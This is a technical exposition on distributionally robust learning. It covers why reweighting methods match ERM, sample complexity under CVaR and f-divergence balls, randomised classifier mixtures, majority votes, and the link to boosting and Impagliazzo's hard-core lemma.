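Networks that fit their training data perfectly all have zero 0-1 error on it, and their surrogate losses may barely differ either. If the mean cross-entropy is 0.001, for instance, CVaR at level 0.05 is at most 0.02, because it can increase an example's weight by at most a factor of 20. As the fit improves, the objectives of ERM and robust training both approach zero, and the network that each method finds depends on the initialisation and the optimiser's path.

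*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that reweighting methods often find the same classifier as ERM. "Generalised reweighting" covers any procedure that weights each example at every step and then updates the model to reduce the weighted loss. The weights can be fixed or depend on the current losses, so the family includes ERM, importance weighting and most forms of distributionally robust optimisation.

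Linear models with squared loss show why the weights may not matter. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the proportions of the combination, but the parameters stay within the space that such combinations can reach from the starting point. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in this space fits all the training data, so any reweighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero must converge to it. In an experiment on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, importance weighting and a robust method that upweights whole groups all converged to the same parameters.

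The other results need further conditions, and all of them assume that training continues indefinitely.

| Model and loss | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Independent inputs; training loss goes to zero | Same parameters as ERM |
| Wide network, squared loss | Weights settle at positive values; small steps | Same outputs as ERM, up to a gap that vanishes as width grows |
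| Linear, logistic loss | Independent inputs; weights settle at positive values; small steps | Same decision boundary as ERM, the one with the largest minimum margin |
| Wide network, logistic loss, L2 penalty | As for the wide network above, with a penalty weak enough to leave a small training loss | Same predictions as a fixed large-margin classifier, except close to its boundary |

The wide networks must be fully connected, with smooth activation functions, which excludes the popular ReLU. Their parameters must also stay close enough to the starting point for a linear approximation to hold throughout training. An unpenalised logistic loss violates this condition by driving the parameters to infinity, so the researchers add an L2 penalty on the distance from the starting point. With squared loss, a penalty changes the outputs substantially only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training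 data. If the training loss falls below ε, the outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of √ε.

The theorems for logistic loss also require positive weights, so they do not cover exact CVaR training. It gives zero weight to all but the worst α fraction of examples at every step, so, ties aside, at least one example's weight must keep returning to zero. The result in the first row of the table still applies, because it depends only on the training loss reaching zero.

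Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not behave like their linear approximations, and that robust methods sometimes beat ERM if training stops early. But they say large benchmark comparisons found no significant improvement in real applications, even with early stopping. As remedies, they suggest more or augmented data, starting from a pretrained model, losses that require larger margins on smaller groups, and losses whose tails fall more slowly than the logistic loss. I think their argument convincingly explains why reweighting can make so little difference to a model that fits all its training data. It is weaker as a prediction about any particular network, because practitioners rarely train until the loss reaches zero and often use architectures the theorems don't cover.

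### How many examples a low worst-case error needs

A classifier that makes no training errors may still make errors in the population. Aigner-Horev and colleagues ask how many examples a learner needs for its worst-case population error to be within ε of the lowest in the base class, with probability at least 1 − δ. This number depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It also depends on whether the learner can assume that some classifier in the class makes no errors (the realisable case) or cannot (the agnostic case).

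Without any shift, the required number of examples is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. For a Cressie–Read ball of order k > 1 and small ε, the corresponding rates are

$$n_{\text{real}} \asymp \max\!\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{k_*}}\right\}\big(d + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\big),$$

$$n_{\text{agn}} \asymp \max\!\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\; \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\max(k_*,\,2)}}\right\}\big(d + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\big).$$

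The symbol ≍ hides constants that depend on k and, in the agnostic case, logarithmic factors. Ordinary ERM attains both rates up to logarithmic factors, so the learner does not need a special robust algorithm. A method based on majority votes removes the logarithmic factor in the realisable case. The lower bounds apply to any learner that returns a deterministic classifier, even one from outside the base class, but not to random-draw ensembles.

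More data are needed because the inflation map is steep near zero. Take a chi-squared ball with ρ = 1/2 and a target worst-case error of 10%. The average error p must satisfy

$$p + \sqrt{p(1-p)} = 0.1,$$

which gives p = 0.00845, or about 0.85%. A worst-case error of 1% requires an average error of just under 0.01%. Cutting the worst-case error by a factor of ten thus means cutting the average error by a factor of about 86. In the realisable case, where the average error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, this takes about 86 times as much data instead of ten.

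A developer also needs more examples to test a finished classifier's worst-case error than its average error. If the classifier makes no errors on 29 new examples, the developer can be 95% confident that its average error is below 10%. To be equally confident that its worst-case error over this chi-squared ball is below 10%, the developer needs 353 new examples without an error.

The agnostic rate changes character at k = 2. With n examples, the sampling error in an error rate near p is about √(pd/n), so small error rates are the easiest to estimate. But the inflation map then multiplies this sampling error by its slope, which is roughly (ρ/p)^(1/k) when p is small. The product is

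$$\rho^{1/k}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;p^{\,1/2-1/k}.$$

When k = 2, the last factor is 1, so the two effects cancel at every small error rate. When k < 2, the product grows as p falls, so classifiers with almost no errors are the hardest to assess. When k > 2, the product grows with p, so the difficulty comes mainly from classifiers near the saturation point, and the required sample size grows like 1/ε², as it does without a shift.

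| Ambiguity set (fixed radius) | Data needed to halve ε, realisable | Data needed to halve ε, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 times | 4 times |
| Cressie–Read, k = 1.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| Chi-squared, k = 2 | 4 times | 4 times |
| Cressie–Read, k = 3 | 2.8 times | 4 times |

These figures hold for small ε and ignore logarithms. CVaR is easier, because its inflation map has a slope of at most 1/α. The same reasoning gives CVaR the usual exponents, but it requires about 1/α times as much data.

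In earlier work, Zhou and Liu show that the excess worst-case loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(2k\*)), apart from a term for the complexity of the class. For the chi-squared ball, this implies a sample size of order 1/ε⁴, whereas Aigner-Horev and colleagues need only 1/ε² because they track how the map's slope varies with the error rate. But Zhou and Liu's bound also covers other bounded losses, including the hinge loss on bounded data. It is also relevant to a question that Hu and colleagues left open, whether robust training on a sample approaches the population solution when the radius stays fixed. The bound shows that for bounded losses and Cressie–Read balls, the excess loss goes to zero if the class is not too complex.

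The rates do not extend to KL balls. With a KL radius of 1/2, a worst-case error of 10% requires an average error of about 0.026%, and testing for it takes about 11,400 new examples without an error. A worst-case error of 1% would require an average error below 10⁻²⁴, which no feasible amount of data could confirm. Aigner-Horev and colleagues suspect that the sample size may grow faster than any power of 1/ε, and leave the correct rates as an open problem. Their suspicion seems right for the realisable case. A worst-case error of ε requires an average error of order εe^(−ρ/ε), so the classical lower bound implies that the number of examples grows at least exponentially in ρ/ε. The agnostic case is at least as hard because it includes every realisable one, but how much harder it is remains unsettled.

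## How a random choice between classifiers lowers the worst-case error

The proof that the ERM classifier is optimal against reweighting does not cover mixtures, which are ensembles that choose a classifier at random. A mixture's worst-case error depends on how its errors are spread over the data as well as how many it makes. It can therefore be lower than the ERM classifier's, even if the mixture makes more errors on average. We assume the adversary knows the classifiers and their probabilities but not the outcome of each draw.

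### Spreading the errors

The idea that a random choice can improve the worst case is older than its use in machine learning. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, illustrate it with a game based on the Ellsberg urn, which contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the ball has that colour and winning $1 otherwise. Whichever colour the player names, all the balls might have it, so the worst case is a certain loss of $1. But if the player tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, the expected payoff is zero whatever the urn contains.

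If the player knew the proportions, tossing the coin would not help, because the average of two expected payoffs is never higher than the larger one. For the same reason, a mixture of classifiers never has a lower average error than the ERM classifier, so it can help only when the distribution is unknown.

A small classification problem has the same structure. Suppose there are ten equally weighted examples, the base class has three classifiers, and the mixture draws each with probability 1/3. The table shows the expected loss on each example.

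| | Examples 1–2 | Examples 3–5 | Examples 6–8 | Examples 9–10 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (ERM) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| f₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| Equal mixture | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 26.7% |

For CVaR at level 0.2, the adversary can put all the weight on any two examples. Each of the three classifiers gets at least two examples wrong, so each has a worst-case error of 100%. The mixture errs with probability 1/3 on its worst examples, so its worst-case error is 33.3%, although its average error is higher than that of f₁. (A majority vote of the three would get all ten examples right.)

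The inflation map no longer applies, because it assumes that every loss is either 0 or 1. Under that assumption, an average error of 26.7% would become a CVaR of 100% at this level.

The difference is easier to see with a chi-squared ball. For a small enough radius ρ, the worst-case expected loss is the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the loss's standard deviation. A deterministic classifier with an average error of 26.7% has a loss variance of 0.196. The equal mixture has the same mean loss but a variance of only 0.018, so the adversary can raise its expected loss by much less.

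### At equal average error, randomising never hurts

If a deterministic classifier has average error p, any randomised classifier with the same average error has a CVaR at most as high at every level α (Zhai and colleagues, Proposition 2).

The adversary can multiply an example's weight by at most 1/α, so the expected loss after reweighting is at most p/α. It is also at most 1, because no example has an expected loss above 1. The randomised classifier's CVaR is therefore at most min(1, p/α), which equals the deterministic classifier's CVaR.

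Zhai and colleagues describe the randomised classifier's CVaR as "consistently lower", but they prove only that it is never higher than the deterministic classifier's. If p is below α, the two are equal exactly when the examples that the mixture has any chance of getting wrong make up at most a fraction α of the data. The adversary can then raise all of them to the maximum weight, just as with a deterministic classifier. If p is at least α, the two are equal exactly when the mixture is certain to err on at least a fraction α of the data.

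One published example has five classifiers, each with an average accuracy of 90%, and at least four of them classify every example correctly. This happens, for instance, if each classifier errs on a different ten of 100 examples. At level α = 0.1, a single classifier has a CVaR of 1. The equal mixture has an expected loss of 0.2 on fifty examples and 0 on the other fifty, so its CVaR is 0.2, and its average accuracy is still 90%. Once α reaches 0.5, the adversary must spread its weight over at least fifty examples, and the mixture and the single classifiers have the same CVaR.

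The limit of 0.2 holds for any reweighting, not just those that CVaR permits. If a mixture errs with probability at most s on every example, its expected error is at most s under any weights. Choosing with equal probability among five classifiers, no two of which err on the same example, therefore guarantees a worst-case error of at most 0.2. With ten such classifiers, the guarantee is at most 0.1.

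### The same result for every f-divergence

Zhai and colleagues prove Proposition 2 only for CVaR, but it also holds for every f-divergence ball. The following derivation starts from the dual form of the worst-case loss, which Duchi and Namkoong use to turn the adversary's maximisation into a minimisation over two numbers, γ and η:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0,\;\eta} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\gamma f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\gamma}\right)\right] + \gamma\rho + \eta \right\}.$$

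Here f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. (*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) prints the formula without the expectation over P, which it needs.)

Fix γ and η, and write φ(ℓ) for the term inside the expectation. Since f\* is a maximum of straight lines, it is convex, and so is φ. A convex curve lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, so for any loss ℓ between 0 and 1,

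$$\varphi(\ell) \le (1-\ell)\,\varphi(0) + \ell\,\varphi(1).$$

Averaging both sides over the data turns the left side into the mixture's term in the dual and the right side into (1 − p)φ(0) + pφ(1), the term for a deterministic classifier with average error p. The inequality holds for every γ and η, so it also holds after minimising over them. The mixture's worst-case error is therefore at most the inflation map's value at p.

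To see this more intuitively, suppose the adversary could reweight every pair of an example and a drawn classifier. Each pair is either right or wrong, and a share p of them is wrong, so the earlier proof would apply and the worst-case error would be the inflation map's value at p. But the real adversary can reweight only the examples, and cannot change the probabilities of drawing each classifier. Randomising helps to the extent that this restriction lowers the error the adversary can cause.

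Neither version of the result guarantees that a mixture has a lower worst-case error than the ERM classifier, because both compare classifiers with the same average error. A mixture's average error is the weighted average of its members' errors, so it is higher than the ERM classifier's unless every member also minimises empirical risk. Whether spreading errors more evenly makes up for the higher average depends on the base class and the ambiguity set.

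### The lowest worst-case error of any mixture

On n training examples there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of right and wrong answers, so we can treat even an infinite base class as a finite list of classifiers $h_1, \dots, h_m$. A mixture draws $h_t$ with probability $\lambda_t$. Its expected error under a reweighting Q is the weighted average of the members' errors:

$$\sum_{t=1}^m \lambda_t\,\mathrm{err}_Q(h_t).$$

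This expression is linear in the learner's probabilities and in the adversary's weights. The learner can choose any set of probabilities. The adversary's options also form a convex set, because the average of two permitted reweightings is itself permitted, both for CVaR and for f-divergence balls. Under these conditions, von Neumann's minimax theorem for convex sets gives

$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \sum_{t} \lambda_t\,\mathrm{err}_Q(h_t) \;=\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\,\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \mathrm{err}_Q(h).$$

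The left side is the lowest worst-case error that any mixture can achieve. On the right side, the adversary chooses the reweighting first, and the learner then picks the best single classifier for it. Randomising would not help the learner, because an average of errors is never below the smallest error. V denotes the common value of the two sides.

Zhai and colleagues use linear programming duality to prove the identity for CVaR and a given list of trained classifiers. They state it in terms of accuracy, so the adversary chooses weights that minimise the best classifier's accuracy. The convexity argument extends the identity to f-divergence balls.

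The identity also explains why mixtures can do better. To keep the worst-case error at or below 20%, a deterministic learner needs a single classifier that errs on at most 20% of the data under every permitted reweighting. If the learner can randomise, it is enough for the base class to contain a classifier with an error of at most 20% for each permitted reweighting, and these classifiers can differ between reweightings.

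No mixture can have a worst-case error below the ERM classifier's average error, because the adversary can leave the data unchanged. If an ERM classifier has an average error of 10% and a worst-case error of 40%, a mixture can lower the worst-case error by at most 30 percentage points.

Delage and Saif (2018), in *The Value of Randomized Solutions in Mixed-Integer Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, study the same gain in decisions with discrete options, such as where to build a warehouse. They show that, for convex costs and risk measures, the gain from randomising is never more than that from relaxing the discrete problem to a convex one. The two gains are equal when the decision maker judges decisions by expected cost and the cost is linear in the decision, apart from a constant. Choosing a classifier meets these conditions. The choice can be written as a 1 for the chosen classifier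 and a 0 for every other. The relaxation allows fractions that sum to 1, and these fractions are the probabilities of picking each classifier in the mixture.

Their results also bound how many classifiers a mixture needs. If the decision is a vector of n numbers, some optimal random strategy uses at most n + 1 decisions. A classifier's n losses on the training data form such a vector, so n + 1 classifiers are enough, however large the base class is.

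Finding the optimal probabilities for a given list of classifiers is a convex problem. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, solve problems of this type with the Hedge algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities. In each round, it finds the adversary's best reply and shifts probability towards the classifiers with lower error under that reply. For I classifiers with losses between 0 and 1, they show that averaging the probabilities over 2 ln(I)/ε² rounds, rounded up, brings the worst-case error within ε of V. With 100 classifiers and ε = 0.01, that is about 92,000 rounds, each requiring a new worst-case reweighting.

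### When the ERM classifier is still the best choice

The minimax identity gives an exact test for whether randomising can help. An ERM classifier has the lowest worst-case error among all mixtures if and only if, under at least one of its worst-case reweightings, no other classifier in the base class has a lower error.

Suppose Q is a worst-case reweighting for h, and no other classifier has a lower error under Q. Then every classifier, and so every mixture, has an error under Q of at least W(h), the worst-case error of h. No mixture can therefore have a lower worst-case error than h. Conversely, suppose h is optimal, so that W(h) = V, the lowest worst-case error any mixture can achieve. By the minimax identity, every classifier has an error of at least V under some permitted reweighting. The error of h can't exceed V under any permitted reweighting, so it equals V under this one. This is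 therefore a worst-case reweighting for h, and no other classifier has a lower error under it. Together, h and the reweighting form a saddle point, where each is a best reply to the other.

For chi-squared balls, KL balls and the other Cressie–Read balls, the test reduces to counting errors. As long as W(h) is below 1, h has only one worst-case reweighting, the two-factor one from the proof for deterministic classifiers. If h has average error p > 0 and worst-case error q, the ratio of the factor for errors to the factor for correct examples is

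$$R = \frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}.$$

Another classifier corrects some of h's errors and makes some new ones. In the reweighted data, each corrected error has R times the weight of each new one. So h is optimal among mixtures exactly when every other classifier makes at least R new errors for each of h's errors it corrects.

When a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5 raises the ERM classifier's error from 10% to 40%, R is 6. Some mixture then has a lower worst-case error than the ERM classifier if the base class contains a classifier that makes fewer than six new errors for each one it corrects. If two classifiers have equally low average errors but make different mistakes, each makes one new error for every error of the other's that it corrects, so some mixture of them has a lower worst-case error at every positive radius.

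In CVaR, the adversary is more flexible. When α is above the ERM classifier's average error p, the adversary raises the weight of every example the ERM classifier gets wrong to the maximum. It can then divide the remaining weight of 1 − p/α among the correctly classified examples in many ways, provided that none exceeds the maximum. The ERM classifier stays optimal if, under some division, every alternative has a weighted error at least as high as the ERM classifier's. The same division has to work against every alternative, so checking them one at a time is not enough.

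When α is at or below the ERM classifier's average error, CVaR reaches its maximum, and every deterministic classifier in the base class has a worst-case error of 1. A mixture of these classifiers can do better if and only if the examples that every classifier in the class gets wrong make up less than a fraction α of the data.

If these common errors have total probability at least α, the adversary can put all its weight on them, and every mixture is certain to be wrong. If their total probability is less than α, a mixture that gives positive probability to every error pattern in the base class has an expected loss below 1 everywhere except on the common errors. The adversary can't put all its weight on those, so the mixture's CVaR is below 1. The same condition applies to a saturated f-divergence ball, with α replaced by the average error at which the inflation map reaches 1.

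Mislabelled examples are a plausible source of shared errors, since accurate classifiers will tend to miss them all. Suppose the labels of examples 9 and 10 were wrong and all three classifiers missed them. At level 0.2, the adversary could put all the weight on those two examples, and no mixture of the three classifiers would help. At level 0.3, it would have to include a third example, on which the equal mixture errs with probability 1/3. The mixture would then have a CVaR of 77.8%, compared with 100% for each single classifier.

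### The ten examples at other budgets

With the original labels, the best choice depends on α.

| CVaR level α | f₁ (ERM) | Equal mixture | Best possible mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.6 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 33.3% | 25% |
| 1 | 20% | 26.7% | 20% |

The best value can't be above 33.3%, because no two of the classifiers err on the same example. Their errors under any reweighting therefore sum to at most 1, so at least one of them errs on no more than a third of the weight. To hold all three at a third, the adversary must put a weight of 1/6 on each of examples 1 and 2 and 1/9 on each of examples 3 to 8. It can give an example a weight of at most 1/(10α), so it can do this only if α is at most 0.6.

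When α is above 0.6, f₁ passes the saddle-point test. At α = 0.8, its worst-case reweightings put 0.125 on each of examples 1 and 2, which gives it an error of 25%. If the adversary spreads the remaining 0.75 evenly over the other eight examples, f₂ and f₃ each have an error of about 28%, so no mixture can have a worst-case error below 25%. The equal mixture has a worst-case error of 33.3%, which is worse than using f₁, the ERM classifier, alone.

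For the chi-squared ball with ρ = 0.5, f₁ has a worst-case error of 60%, and the equal mixture again has 33.3%. The inflation map reaches 1 at 50%, so the adversary can move all the weight onto the 80% of examples with an expected loss of 1/3. For a KL ball of the same radius, the worst-case error is about 66% for f₁ and 33.3% for the mixture.

The best mixture often favours one classifier over the others. For a chi-squared radius of 0.05, f₁ has a worst-case error of 32.6%, and an equal mixture of the three classifiers has 30.9%. Drawing f₁ half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time lowers the worst-case error to 30%. The adversary's best reply gives examples 1 and 2 a weight of 0.15 each, examples 3 to 8 a weight of 0.1 each, and examples 9 and 10 a weight of 0.05 each. All three classifiers then have an error of exactly 30%, so this mixture and this reweighting form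 a saddle point. The mixture's average error is 25%.

The exchange test gives the radius at which randomising starts to help. Compared with f₁, f₂ and f₃ each correct two errors and make three new ones, or 1.5 new errors per correction. R reaches 1.5 when the adversary can raise the error of f₁ to 3/11 (27.3%), which takes a chi-squared radius of about 0.017. f₁ is therefore the best choice only against very small shifts.

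### How much the gain is worth

Lowering the worst-case error raises the average error on unshifted data. In the ten-example case, the ERM classifier always misclassifies examples 1 and 2, while the equal mixture misclassifies each with probability 1/3, which removes 1.33 expected errors. But the mixture also misclassifies each of examples 3 to 8 with probability 1/3, and the ERM classifier always gets these right, so this adds two expected errors. The average error rises from 20% to 26.7%, and the added errors fall on the people behind examples 3 to 8. A developer who expects little or no shift should keep the ERM classifier.

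Results from other fields show that the size of the gain depends greatly on the problem. In one example from Delage and colleagues, a manager must choose one of five projects whose chances of success are uncertain. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million, while choosing randomly among three of the projects raises this to $1.48 million. (The paper attributes the first figure to project 5, but its formula gives that value for project 1.) The random choice does better because the adversary has a limited budget for lowering the chances of success and must divide it among the projects.

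Delage and Saif report smaller gains. In their two-town example, a company must decide where to build a warehouse without knowing which town will have the demand. Choosing the town by coin toss halves the worst-case expected transport cost but leaves the building cost unchanged, so the total falls by at most 25%. In larger simulated problems, randomising reduced the worst-case expected cost by up to 31% when assigning tasks, but by less when siting facilities.

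In classification, even a large reduction in worst-case error can be worthless. Suppose there are two labels, and the base class contains one classifier that always predicts the first and another that always predicts the second. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives an error probability of 1/2 on every example, so no reweighting can raise the error above 50%. An ERM classifier with an average error of 5% has a CVaR of 100% at level 0.05. The coin toss is therefore much better as measured by CVaR, even though it ignores the input and is wrong ten times as often on unshifted data.

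A developer who minimises only worst-case error may therefore get a mixture that achieves a low worst-case error by guessing. The problem shows up in the average error, which the developer can limit when choosing the probabilities. The more useful mixtures combine classifiers that are each nearly as accurate as the ERM classifier but make different mistakes. In the five-classifier case, the mixture cuts the CVaR at level 0.1 from 100% to 20% without increasing the average error.

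## Random choice compared with majority vote

A majority vote among those five classifiers would make no errors, because on every example at least four of them are right. The random draw errs 10% of the time. In the ten-example case, the vote is also always right, while the equal mixture has a CVaR of 33.3% at level 0.2. In the worst case, drawing at random does better than any single classifier but worse than the vote.

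The theorem about deterministic classifiers allows this because it covers only the base class, which doesn't include the vote. But the example casts doubt on what the randomness contributes. If the members err on different examples, a deterministic vote can often make better use of their disagreement than a random draw can. Randomness has a clearer role when the labels are noisy, because no vote can predict a label that varies between identical inputs. To separate these effects, we assume two labels, +1 and −1, and measure the worst case mainly by CVaR.

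### From a low CVaR to an accurate vote

A vote errs on an example only if members with at least half the total weight err on it (we count ties as errors). The mixture's expected loss on that example is then at least 1/2. The vote's loss, which is 0 or 1, is therefore never more than twice the mixture's expected loss on the same example. Averaging over any reweighting Q gives

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(\text{vote}) \le 2\,\mathrm{err}_Q(\text{mixture}).$$

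Suppose the mixture has a CVaR of c at level α, with c below 1/2. The vote's CVaR is at most 2c, which is below 1. Since the vote is deterministic, its CVaR is its average error divided by α, so its average error is at most 2αc, which is less than α.

For example, if a mixture has a CVaR of 30% at level 0.1, its majority vote errs on at most 6% of the data. With n training examples and α = 1/n, CVaR is the largest expected loss on any example. If this loss is below 1/2, the vote's average error is below 1/n, so it makes no training errors.

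### Moving the threshold

The factor of two allows the vote to do worse than the mixture. Suppose there are ten equally weighted examples and five classifiers, A to E. A, B and C misclassify example 1, whose label is +1. C, D and E misclassify example 2, whose label is −1. C makes no other errors, and A, B, D and E each misclassify a different two of the remaining eight examples.

| Rule | Average error | CVaR, α = 0.4 |
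|---|---|---|
| C (ERM) | 20% | 50% |
| Equal mixture | 28% | 40% |
| Majority vote | 20% | 50% |
| Predict +1 on two or more votes | 10% | 25% |

The majority vote gets examples 1 and 2 wrong, just as C does. Lowering the number of votes needed for +1 from three to two corrects example 1. Example 2 stays wrong, and the other predictions don't change because each of those examples has four votes for its correct label.

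Under CVaR, some threshold always does at least as well as the mixture if the mixture's CVaR, c, is below 1/2. To prove this, let s(x) be the weighted average of the members' labels, which lies between −1 and +1, and let m = y s(x) be the margin on an example with label y. The mixture's expected loss on that example is (1 − m)/2, so the mean margin over the worst α fraction of the data is a = 1 − 2c, which is positive because c is below 1/2. Let u be the largest margin within that fraction.

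Suppose we draw a threshold t uniformly between −u and u, and predict +1 when s(x) exceeds t. This rule misclassifies an example with probability at most (u − m)/(2u) if m is below u, and with probability zero otherwise. Only examples in the worst α fraction have margins below u. The average error over all thresholds is therefore at most

$$\alpha\,\frac{u-a}{2u} = \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(1-\frac{a}{u}\Big) \le \frac{\alpha}{2}(1-a) = \alpha c,$$

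where the inequality holds because u is at most 1. At least one fixed threshold does no worse than this average, so it gives a deterministic rule with an average error of at most αc and a CVaR of at most c.

With two labels, a random draw from an ensemble can have a lower CVaR than every threshold vote among the ensemble's members only if the draw's own CVaR is at least 1/2. This result applies to the data the developer uses to calculate the CVaR and pick the threshold, and both may look worse on new data. It also depends on the shape of the CVaR budget and fails for chi-squared balls.

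### Smooth boosting and the hard-core lemma

The minimax identity implies that a mixture with a CVaR of at most 1/2 − γ exists if and only if, under every permitted reweighting, some base classifier has an error of at most 1/2 − γ. A weak learner is a procedure that finds such classifiers, and γ is its advantage over guessing. A boosting algorithm calls a weak learner repeatedly on reweighted data and combines the resulting classifiers into a more accurate one, often by a vote.

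A smooth booster avoids putting too much weight on any one example. Servedio (2003) used such an algorithm in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* to learn from partly corrupted data. The CVaR cap is a smoothness condition of this kind.

The same cap appears in complexity theory, in the hard-core lemma that Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995. Suppose every circuit of a given size gets a particular function wrong on at least a fraction δ of its inputs, though different circuits may fail on different inputs. The lemma shows that a single reweighting of the inputs, which increases no weight by more than a factor of 1/δ, makes every circuit of a somewhat smaller size do barely better than guessing.

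*Impagliazzo hardcore predicate lemma* (Nandakumar, 2023) gives a proof that is essentially our argument from CVaR to votes. Suppose that no such hard core exists, so that under every permitted reweighting some small circuit is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. By the minimax theorem, one mixture of small circuits is that accurate under all permitted reweightings. The inputs on which the mixture is right with probability below 1/2 + γ must make up less than a fraction δ of the total, since otherwise a permitted reweighting could put all its weight on them and bring the mixture's accuracy below 1/2 + γ. A majority vote of enough circuits drawn from the mixture is right on every other input, so its error is below δ, which contradicts the assumption that the function is hard.

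On an input that is not tough, the chance that at least half of t independent draws are wrong is at most exp(−2γ²t), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 such inputs and γ = 0.1, 461 draws bring the expected number of inputs wrongly decided by majority vote below one, so some set of 461 circuits must decide all of them correctly.

Impagliazzo's own proof builds the vote one circuit at a time, and Klivans and Servedio, in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, showed that it is a boosting algorithm. It starts with a weight of 1 on every input. In each round, it adds a circuit that beats guessing under the current weights. It then gives full weight to inputs on which the vote is wrong or tied, no weight to those the vote gets right by a wide margin, and an intermediate weight to those it gets right by a narrow margin. The algorithm stops when the average weight falls below δ. Until then, rescaling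 the weights into a probability distribution raises none of them by more than a factor of 1/δ, which is the CVaR cap at level δ. When it stops, every input that the vote gets wrong has a weight of 1, so these inputs make up less than a fraction δ of the total.

The density of a hard core is its average weight, with each weight at most 1. Impagliazzo obtained a density of δ, and Thomas Holenstein doubled it to 2δ in 2005. If some circuit in the class has an error of δ, the density cannot be much above 2δ, because a circuit that is wrong on about half of the hard core has an overall error of about half the core's density. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, trace the factor of two to the hinge loss, which is at least twice the 0-1 loss when the scores are suitably rounded to labels.

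Their version of the lemma uses a vote with an adjustable threshold, as in the argument above. If a mixture's CVaR at level α is just under 1/2, the plain vote is guaranteed an average error below α, and the vote with the best threshold an average error below α/2. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) shows that hard-core constructions with the optimal density are also agnostic boosting algorithms, which don't require any classifier to fit the data perfectly.

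An accurate vote may need many members. Suppose each input has 101 binary features, all combinations are equally likely, and the correct label is the value that most features take. Each base classifier predicts the value of a single feature. A classifier drawn at random is wrong 46% of the time on average, and 49.5% of the time when the features split 51 to 50, while a majority vote of all 101 is always right.

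*The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) uses this majority function to show that a much smaller combination can fail. With k features, on every set containing a fixed fraction of the inputs, some single feature has an advantage γ of order 1/√k. But any rule that reads only k/2 features agrees with the majority on less than 80% of inputs, so the number of members must grow like 1/γ² in this case. Blanc and colleagues also prove a corresponding loss for circuits.

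Voting also helps only if the base class is too narrow to contain the vote. Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011) note that existing proofs of the hard-core lemma assume hardness for a class that can compute majorities. If the base class contains every majority vote of its members, the ERM classifier makes no more training errors than any such vote, and voting cannot lower the worst-case error on those data.

### When the labels are noisy

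The hard-core lemma and the analysis by Zhai and colleagues both assume one correct label per input. Suppose instead that a single input has its less likely label with probability η < 1/2. The Bayes classifier predicts the more likely label and has an average error of η. Any vote must choose one of the two labels, so its error is either η or 1 − η, and adding more members can't improve on the Bayes classifier.

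Let W be the Bayes classifier's worst-case error, which the inflation map gives from η. Consider a mixture that predicts the less likely label with probability λ, where λ is at most 1/2. If the adversary raises that label's share to q, the mixture's expected error is

$$q(1-\lambda) + (1-q)\lambda = q + \lambda(1-2q).$$

This never falls as q grows, so the adversary chooses q = W, and the worst-case error is W + λ(1 − 2W). When W is below 1/2, any randomising makes it higher. When W is above 1/2, the best choice is λ = 1/2, a fair coin. (With λ above 1/2, the mixture would err more than half the time even on unshifted data.) The lowest worst-case error is therefore

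$$\min\left(\tfrac12,\; W\right),$$

and the coin beats the Bayes classifier exactly when the latter's worst-case error exceeds 1/2.

Under CVaR, this happens when α is below 2η. Under a chi-squared ball, it happens when

$$\rho > \frac{(1/2-\eta)^2}{2\eta(1-\eta)}.$$

At η = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.095, which is also the radius at which robust logistic training began to give every input a score of zero in the earlier example.

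Most real datasets would contain both clear and ambiguous inputs. Suppose half the inputs are clean, and each input in the other half has its less likely label 40% of the time. The Bayes classifier has an average error of 20%. A classifier that predicts correctly on the clean half and tosses a fair coin on the noisy half has an average error of 25%.

| CVaR level α | Bayes classifier | Coin toss on the noisy half |
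|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 66.7% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% |

At α = 0.3, the coin lowers the worst-case error from 66.7% to 50%. No other rule can do better, because the adversary can put all its weight on the noisy half and make the two labels equally likely there, so that every classifier, vote or mixture errs half the time. To do this, the adversary multiplies the weight of the less likely labels by 2.5 and that of the more likely ones by 1.67, both within the limit of 3.33.

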